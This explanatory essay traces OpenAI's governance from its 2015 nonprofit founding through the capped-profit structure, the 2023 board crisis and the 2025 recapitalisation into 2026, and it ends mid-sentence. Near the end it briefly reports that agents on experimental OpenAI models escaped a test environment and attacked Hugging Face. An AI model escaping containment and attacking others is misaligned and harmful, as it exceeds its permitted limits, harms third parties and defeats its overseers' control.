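When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit, it argued that researchers who did not owe anyone a financial return could concentrate on what was good for people. It also argued that if human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", in the wording reproduced by Conn (2015)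 in *OpenAI Announced*. The copy now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

The legal purpose that OpenAI filed in Delaware was more limited than these hopes. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, the nonprofit law expert describes that purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to open source it (publish it for anyone to use and change) when applicable.

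The founders also thought about dangerous technology from the start. OpenAI (2024) published some of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In November 2015 Altman told Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the other co-chair of OpenAI, that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk already doubted the nonprofit structure and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI released the emails while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so its selection probably favours its own account.

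The 2015 announcement put the funders' commitments at $1 billion. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others did not give.

Donors gave about 13% of the $1 billion pledged. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy* reports a total of $133.2 million in tax filings up to 2021, most of it from before 2019. According to DW, an expert working for Musk put Musk's contribution at $38 million. OpenAI had said in its announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in its first few years, so the low total doesn't by itself show that anyone broke a promise.

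Donations on this scale could cover OpenAI's early costs. In July 2017 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to increase its specialised chips from 600 to 5,000. He thought this would cost at most about $18 million over the next year, including running costs. But he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, perhaps to several billion dollars in total. A month earlier he had written that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. If he was right, a laboratory could not make up for a lack of money by running many small experiments.

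Although OpenAI had no shareholders, its reliance on gifts also meant that Musk, the largest donor, could threaten its survival, because he supplied about a third of them. In late 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. According to notes of a call that September, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*, he wanted the company to still be "essentially philanthropic". He stopped his donations during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, another donor, paid for salaries and operations. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI raised just under $50 million that year, about half its goal. Altman later said it had run "on a shoestring", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

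### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of its principles. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. It said it owed its main fiduciary duty, the duty to put another's interests first, to humanity. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

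The most unusual principle is a promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that laboratories close to AGI would race one another and leave no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

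Suppose a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI is six months behind. If both continue, each has a reason to shorten its safety tests. If OpenAI lends the rival its researchers and chips, the rival can take more time without losing its lead to OpenAI, though it may still fear other competitors. An ordinary company's directors would find it hard to justify this help to shareholders. A nonprofit has an advantage here because it has no owners, and its directors could justify the help as serving its purpose of benefiting the public.

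The promise has weaknesses too. OpenAI judges whether the rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close enough to success, and its leaders will tend to trust their own project more. In the Charter, OpenAI also commits to staying at the cutting edge, reasoning that advocating safety would not be enough. It can use this commitment to justify raising more money and continuing to compete.

OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general in 2025 preserved the promise, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

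### The 2019 structure, layer by layer

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and it said no existing legal form let it raise that money while serving its mission. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, makes the same case in hindsight, stating that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of the first GPT model two years earlier.

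OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which investors supply money and a general partner runs the business. The nonprofit controlled the general partner. Most of OpenAI's staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company. OpenAI later added more companies, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describes the resulting structure.

| Layer | Who has a stake | What it does |
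|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Nobody | Its board controls everything below |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit alone | Gives the nonprofit control of the companies below |
| Holding company | The nonprofit, staff and most investors | Owns most of the operating company |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company | The holding company, with Microsoft as a minority investor | Develops and sells the technology |

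Staff and investors could therefore share in the profits without being able to choose the board. Weiss (2026) uses the term "Aligned Structuring" for this kind of arrangement, in which founders deliberately divide control and economic rights to guide a company's decisions. Partnership tax rules gave OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI had every investor and employee sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and could spend all its income on research. According to Chan Loui, the operating company's agreement advised them to view an investment "in the spirit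 of a donation".

When the nonprofit transferred assets to the new company, it received a capped stake and the right to whatever was left once everyone had reached their caps. OpenAI told the attorney general that, according to an independent valuation, the capped stake matched the assets' fair market value.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license a technology but did not have to, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* explains that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover that system.

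Suppose OpenAI had licensed one model a year to Microsoft, and the board had decided that the fifth was AGI. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the first four, but OpenAI could have withheld the fifth, shared it on other terms or given it away. Excluding AGI limited what a large investor could gain from the most powerful and possibly most dangerous technology.

The exclusion depended on the board declaring that AGI had arrived. This was hard to judge because the Charter's definition of AGI gives no test for "most economically valuable work", and Chan Loui notes that the business had every incentive to say that AGI had not yet arrived. A declaration would also have denied OpenAI's best technology to Microsoft, which supplied its computers. The board never made one under the original terms. The software developer Simon Willison interprets OpenAI's new terms with Microsoft from April 2026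 as ending the exclusion.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI's first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. The table shows how OpenAI would divide the profit from that stake over the years.

| Profit due to the stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
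| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap would benefit the public only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which the founders thought possible. OpenAI said in 2019 that success should create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff. In April 2023 Sutskever said it would be preferable in some ways for OpenAI to be just a nonprofit, but the cost of data centres made this impractical. OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed, according to Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023).

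On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch reported worries that the change might make OpenAI no different from other AI start-ups. Few start-ups return 100 times an early investment, so for most purposes a cap that high is like having none. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a later forum post, criticised the cap as too low. It argues that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would already have brought the first investors to their limit. This overstates their gains, because OpenAI issued new stakes as it grew, reducing each earlier investor's percentage. The cap also applied to payouts, not to the value of a stake on paper. But an investor who expects to reach the cap does have little reason to value further growth, as the post argues.

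Much less is known about the later caps, because OpenAI negotiated them privately. In 2019 it said it expected lower multiples in future rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, another forum post, cites Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". An investor who put in $1 billion under a nine-fold cap could receive at most $9 billion.

Chan Loui, however, gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its investment. Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion by 2023, which would put its cap at $1.3 trillion. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that is hard to reconcile with this, putting the total of all the caps at about $272 billion. If Levine was right and OpenAI had eventually paid out $1 trillion, about $728 billion would have gone to the nonprofit.

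The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also changed the cap, so that the first investors' limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After four compounding increases, the 100-fold cap would be about 207-fold. The investor in the table could then receive $2.07 billion of the $3 billion, leaving the nonprofit $930 million instead of $2 billion. After seven increases, the nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake. The change would have kept the first investors interested in growth at the expense of the charity that the cap was supposed to benefit.

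The nonprofit's income from its own stake also shrank, because its percentage fell each time OpenAI sold stakes or gave them to staff. It was reportedly down to 2% by the end (*The OpenAI governance transition*, a forum post). Almost all the money the nonprofit could hope for therefore lay in profits above the caps, and OpenAI removed the caps in its October 2025 reorganisation.

### November 2023

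By late 2023 OpenAI had ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history, and revenue of more than $1 billion a year. Its nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

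The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, staff or Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples and did not accuse him of endangering anyone. It also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to keep his job.

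Brockman resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023), and three senior researchers left the same day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). One of them, Aleksander Madry, led a team that assessed potential risks from AI, so the dispute was not simply between people who cared about safety and people who cared about money.

On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. The same day most of the staff signed the letter in which they threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part.

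The board could not stop employees from resigning, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to do so much more credible. Employees who leave a laboratory usually lose access to its computers and technology, but Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Altman and the staff might have continued much of the same work there, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees.

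The board gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman and Brockman returned to the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an outside review of the events. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

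The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned major stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. Toner disputed part of this account in May 2024, when she said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes.

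OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that the nonprofit had emerged from the crisis "stronger than ever". It had added five independent directors in the months afterwards, along with a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy.

### Whether the structure or the board was at fault

Several legal scholars blame the structure. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Harvard Law Review, says that Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" brought Altman back, and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. Two law scholars writing in Down To Earth in May 2026 argue that the losing side was the mechanism for holding OpenAI to its Charter. On this view, the nonprofit had authority but almost no resources to exercise it. Chan Loui points out that it had about $19 million in assets in 2022 and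 a part-time volunteer board, and that the staff had moved to the for-profit company and held stakes in it.

Investors had been preparing to buy employees' stakes at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Chan Loui thinks this financial interest explains why so many employees wanted Altman back. OpenAI told the attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted for money. Whatever their motives, nearly everyone able to do the work had a financial reason to side with the company against the board.

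The other view is that the board had enough power and used it badly. It dismissed a popular chief executive, explained the decision in a single vague sentence, and gave the staff no evidence even after they asked for it. It told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and supplier of computers, only shortly before the announcement. It replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, within three days. A board that had documented its concerns, prepared a successor and explained itself to senior staff might have kept enough of their support to survive. WilmerHale's findings about the rushed process support this view, although the firm was working for the new board.

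The comparison with Los Alamos at least partly supports the first view. The US government could replace the laboratory's manager without losing the site or most of the workforce. OpenAI's board could replace the chief executive but could not guarantee that it would keep the computers or the researchers. Better preparation might have reduced this weakness, but it would not have given the nonprofit its own money or computers.

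The crisis also did not test the board's most important power, which was to delay or cancel a model it considered dangerous. The directors had removed Altman over his candour. Employees might have accepted a well-explained delay more readily than the loss of their chief executive, but they might also have resisted a delay that threatened the value of their stakes.

An opinion piece in The Information, based on its author's experience of separating a company from a nonprofit, proposed instead that the two have different boards and that the nonprofit have influence over the company but not control. This would have prevented a crisis like that of November 2023 by taking away the nonprofit's power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have made the company more predictable for investors, but at the public's expense, by removing the authority of the one body with a legal duty to put the mission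 first.

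## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: the recapitalisation and the attorneys general's conditions

The board that took over after the crisis of November 2023 inherited a structure that investors disliked. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business with uncapped shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. About a year later OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company. It had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware stepped in.

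### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2024). The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its rights for shares and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been very rich, but it would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

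OpenAI wanted to recapitalise mainly so that it could raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In May 2025 Altman wrote that building the technology and making it widely available would take hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions. OpenAI argued that investors would not invest that much without conventional shares. Its lawyers later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the company's structure.

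OpenAI also complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the work. In 2019 it had presented this as a strength and had every investor agree that the Charter came first.

The evidence about investors comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in the change, though the terms of the $6.6 billion investment support it. This evidence counts more against the profit caps than against nonprofit control, because the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after OpenAI completed a version of the change that kept the nonprofit in control.

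### Objections and the reversal of May 2025

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", and he thought the original mission should shape decisions on matters such as pricing and safety.

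Musk had already sued OpenAI in August 2024, and Meta urged California's attorney general to block the conversion. Both compete with OpenAI and would gain if it struggled to raise money. The main legal objection, which The News International also reported, is that a public benefit corporation's board has to "balance" its mission against other interests and need not put the mission first. That objection does not depend on the two rivals' motives.

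In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's holdings. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. But press reports in January had put the stake planned for the nonprofit at about $30 billion, and a much higher offer, even a hostile one, made it harder for the board to defend that figure as fair value.

In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to have the charitable assets properly valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. They compared OpenAI's plan to conversions of nonprofit health organisations in the 1990s, such as Blue Cross of California. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit was not converting and that the 1990s cases relied on laws about health facilities. By then OpenAI had changed its plan, so the reply didn't defend the version the petitioners had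 attacked.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, crediting civic leaders and its talks with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms.

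OpenAI still intended to abolish the caps. Altman argued that they made sense when a single AGI project might dominate, but not with many strong AI companies. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a cap reduces investors' returns only if OpenAI makes enormous profits, and strong competition makes such profits less likely. Competition would therefore have made the caps matter less to both investors and the nonprofit.

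The Not For Private Gain campaign worried that the May plan would end the company's duty to put its mission above everything else. The old company's operating agreement imposed that duty, but the directors of an ordinary PBC would not have it.

### The result of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

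Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models verified by an independent panel. The 2019 terms had excluded AGI.

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the old structure, the first plan and the outcome.

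| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit ran the company through the general partner | Shareholders | The Foundation |
| What the directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; they balance interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise they balance interests |
| Nonprofit's power over a release | Full | None | A veto through its safety committee |
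| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion in shares | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

The campaigners concluded that the outcome was much better than the first plan and still worse than what it replaced.

### Control under the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract. The Attorney General agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, and OpenAI made commitments in return. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

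The Foundation controls the PBC through a special type of share called Class N common stock. While the Foundation holds this stock, its board alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also generally needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors.

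This control is separate from the 26% stake. In their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. A charity could therefore sell its stake to fund grants without giving up its say on safety. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, so the control lasts only as long as its directors want it to.

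#### Decisions on safety

Clause 8 departs from the usual balancing in a PBC. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

Suppose the board learns that six more weeks of testing would cost $500 million in sales. The directors must ignore that loss when deciding whether the model is safe to release. They can weigh shareholders' interests as usual when setting the model's price or deciding whether to lobby against an AI law. Not For Private Gain regards the latter as a gap.

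Many decisions fall between these cases. Bracy and Aguilar complain that the PBC's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions", and a launch date is both a commercial and a safety matter. The mission can also give directors a reason to consider money. OpenAI has argued since 2018 that it must stay at the cutting edge to fulfil its mission. A director who believes this could vote for an early release without mentioning shareholders, on the ground that falling behind would harm humanity.

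#### The Safety and Security Committee

The memorandum keeps this committee inside the Foundation. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval, and the attorney general receives a copy of the contract.

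This power is more usable than the one the board tried in 2023. The committee can stop a model without dismissing a popular chief executive or putting other jobs at risk, although a contract still can't stop researchers from leaving after an unpopular decision. OpenAI also agreed that the PBC would give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The nonprofit had no such right in 2023.

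The committee's weaknesses are practical. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, though he may observe its meetings and receives its papers. The memorandum doesn't bar the other members from sitting on both boards. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The campaigners also doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and experts of their own.

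#### The directors

At closing, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says it arranged this "to avoid fragmented governance". But it means the same people act for both the charity and the company it is meant to control. If most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is a weak check, because they would be dismissing themselves.

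The memorandum offers some remedies:

- Within a year, one more Foundation director must stay off the PBC's board.
- Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.
- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board decides who meets this test.

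#### Notice to the attorney general

The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives the state time to study a deal, with experts at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court if necessary, but it doesn't give the state a veto.

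The attorney general's office also has the right to meet members of a Foundation committee twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. The Foundation must notify the office before materially changing the safety committee's authority, but the Foundation does not have to report when the committee approves a risky model. The office can therefore watch for changes to the structure more easily than it can check how well the structure works.

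### Delaware's terms and the shareholders' vote

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the state's attorney general legally represents its beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice lists eight commitments, which largely match California's on Class N control, mission-only safety decisions, the committee and access to technology. Like California, Delaware made the PBC adopt the Charter as its guide. But Not For Private Gain notes that the PBC's certificate of incorporation omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it, so the promise doesn't legally bind the company.

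Neither set of conditions gives the Foundation sole power to remove directors. Under the PBC's certificate, shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The removal power is hard to use while the Foundation keeps its stake. If every share carries one vote and everybody votes, removal needs about 67% of the votes, and shareholders other than the Foundation hold only 74%. About nine in ten of their shares would have to back removal, so Microsoft could block it by voting with the Foundation. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 10%, three-quarters of the other shares would be enough. If the Foundation sold everything but its Class N shares, two-thirds would be enough.

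Even if investors voted to remove directors, the Foundation would choose the replacements. The vote is mainly a warning to individual directors that large investors could remove them for being too cautious. Because of the vote, the Foundation would also weaken its hold on the company if it sold shares to fund grants, despite its separate Class N rights.

### What the nonprofit gave up for 26%

The nonprofit gave up its small existing stake and its right to profits above the caps in exchange for 26% of the shares and a warrant for more. Whether this was a good trade depends on how large the caps were.

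If C is the total of all the caps and V is the total value OpenAI eventually pays out, the old right pays V − C once V is above C, ignoring the warrant and the small earlier stake. The new shares pay 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. Above that, the old right pays more, and the gap grows by 74 cents with every extra dollar paid out.

OpenAI never fully disclosed the caps. Levine estimated that they totalled $272 billion, which would put the crossing point at roughly $368 billion. If Chan Loui's figure is right, Microsoft's cap alone was $1.3 trillion, and the crossing point would be at least $1.76 trillion.

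| Total value paid out | 26% of the shares | Old right, caps of $272 billion | Old right, caps of $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $52 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $228 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $728 billion | Nothing |
| $3 trillion | $780 billion | $2,728 billion | $1,700 billion |

The Foundation's 26% stake, valued at $130 billion, implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. On Levine's figure, the nonprofit seems to have accepted much less than it gave up. Uncertainty widens the gap. If OpenAI had equal chances of paying out $100 billion and $900 billion, the average would still be $500 billion, but the nonprofit's old right would be worth $314 billion on average, because its value can't fall below zero in the bad case and rises sharply in the good one. On Chan Loui's figure, the nonprofit exchanged a remote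 chance of a payout for a stake it can sell.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), defended the deal partly on timing, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas its old right might have paid nothing for decades. The board also took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. California's decision not to object relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

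The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion. The warrant restores a little of the nonprofit's old claim on the gains from extraordinary success, but its full terms are not public. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant also gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed in decisions where its safety committee is supposed to be cautious.

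The nonprofit ended up with a much larger stake than it would have had under the first plan. The stake's reported value was about $30 billion in January 2025. OpenAI later promised more than $100 billion, and the figure then rose to $130 billion. Because OpenAI's valuation was also rising, the percentage is a fairer measure. The $30 billion was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

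### The Foundation's money

The nonprofit's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end of the year, more than those of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. They consisted of $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

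Most of the money is therefore on paper. The Foundation gave about $41 million to just over 200 organisations in 2025, or 2.5 cents for every $100 of its year-end assets. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). A Chinese report from December, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, states that the Foundation had approved that much over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for what it calls AI resilience, which means reducing AI's risks and preparing for them.

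The OpenAI nonprofit's yearly spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when its work moved into the capped-profit company. In 2024 it made grants of only $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that whether the product itself serves humanity matters just as much as the grants.

The Foundation is a public charity, which gives it a good deal of freedom. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be around $7 billion on assets of $140 billion. Becoming a private foundation could also force the Foundation to sell part of its stake, because the law limits private foundations' shareholdings.

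Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's resilience programme. Not For Private Gain had warned a few months earlier that OpenAI might be biased against funding research that exposes risks in its own models. Zaremba knows those models well, but his long attachment to the company raises a similar concern.

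### The first year under the new structure

OpenAI's tax form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, left the word "safely" out of its mission statement. The 2023 version had described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In The Conversation, a scholar of nonprofits interpreted the omission as a sign of changing priorities.

The tax form is weaker evidence of a change in legal duty. The California memorandum defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form can't amend. Delaware's account of the mission still includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

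#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed the purpose for which he gave money. One issue was whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use them only for the agreed purpose. He had also applied to sue in the name of California's attorney general, which the state sometimes allows private people to do, but it refused.

Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and in May the verdict went against him because he had waited too long to sue. This removed a threat to the recapitalisation but did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises to its early donors. That question is now mainly for the attorneys general to decide.

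#### The share sale

In June 2026 OpenAI filed its first paperwork to sell shares to the public. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups to which Bracy and Aguilar belong, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales. The coalition asked the regulator to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed how nonprofit control could affect investors.

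Investors would learn from such a disclosure that they were buying shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' losses when deciding whether a model is safe. If the Foundation's committee halted a major release, the share price could fall sharply even though the directors had followed their own rules. Disclosure would also help the mission, since investors who had accepted this risk in writing would find it harder to complain later.

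#### Directors and their other interests

OpenAI appointed two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC in July 2026. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board. The Foundation then had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the PBC's board.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, critics' assessment of the first year, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board came about six weeks before the deadline. Delaware required two Foundation directors to stay off the PBC's board, and his appointment clearly satisfies that condition. California's slightly different wording refers to "one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and OpenAI had written that a second director would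 "transition" to the Foundation alone. Both phrases suggest that an existing director would leave the PBC's board. Adding a new director instead left nine people on both boards, where a transfer would have left eight.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists directors' holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI, many of them revealed by documents from the Musk trial:

- About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, all held shares in it.
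- OpenAI has discussed buying power from Helion Energy, a company working on nuclear fusion. Altman's stake is worth roughly $1.7 billion.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

The critics call this self-dealing. A director's personal stake does not make a contract unlawful if directors who have no stake approve it on fair terms, and a large AI company can hardly avoid buying chips and electricity. OpenAI says it tightened its conflict-of-interest policy after the 2023 crisis, and the memorandum requires a robust policy. But OpenAI counts both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors, and their holdings show how much depends on the PBC's board deciding who is independent.

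The critics point out that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, one shortly before its agents attacked another company in July 2026. OpenAI responded to the attack partly by asking California's governor for stronger legal rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. They also treat the new mission wording as part of the recapitalisation, which overstates the importance of a line on a tax form.

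### The pauses of 2026 and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI then slowed its own work several times:

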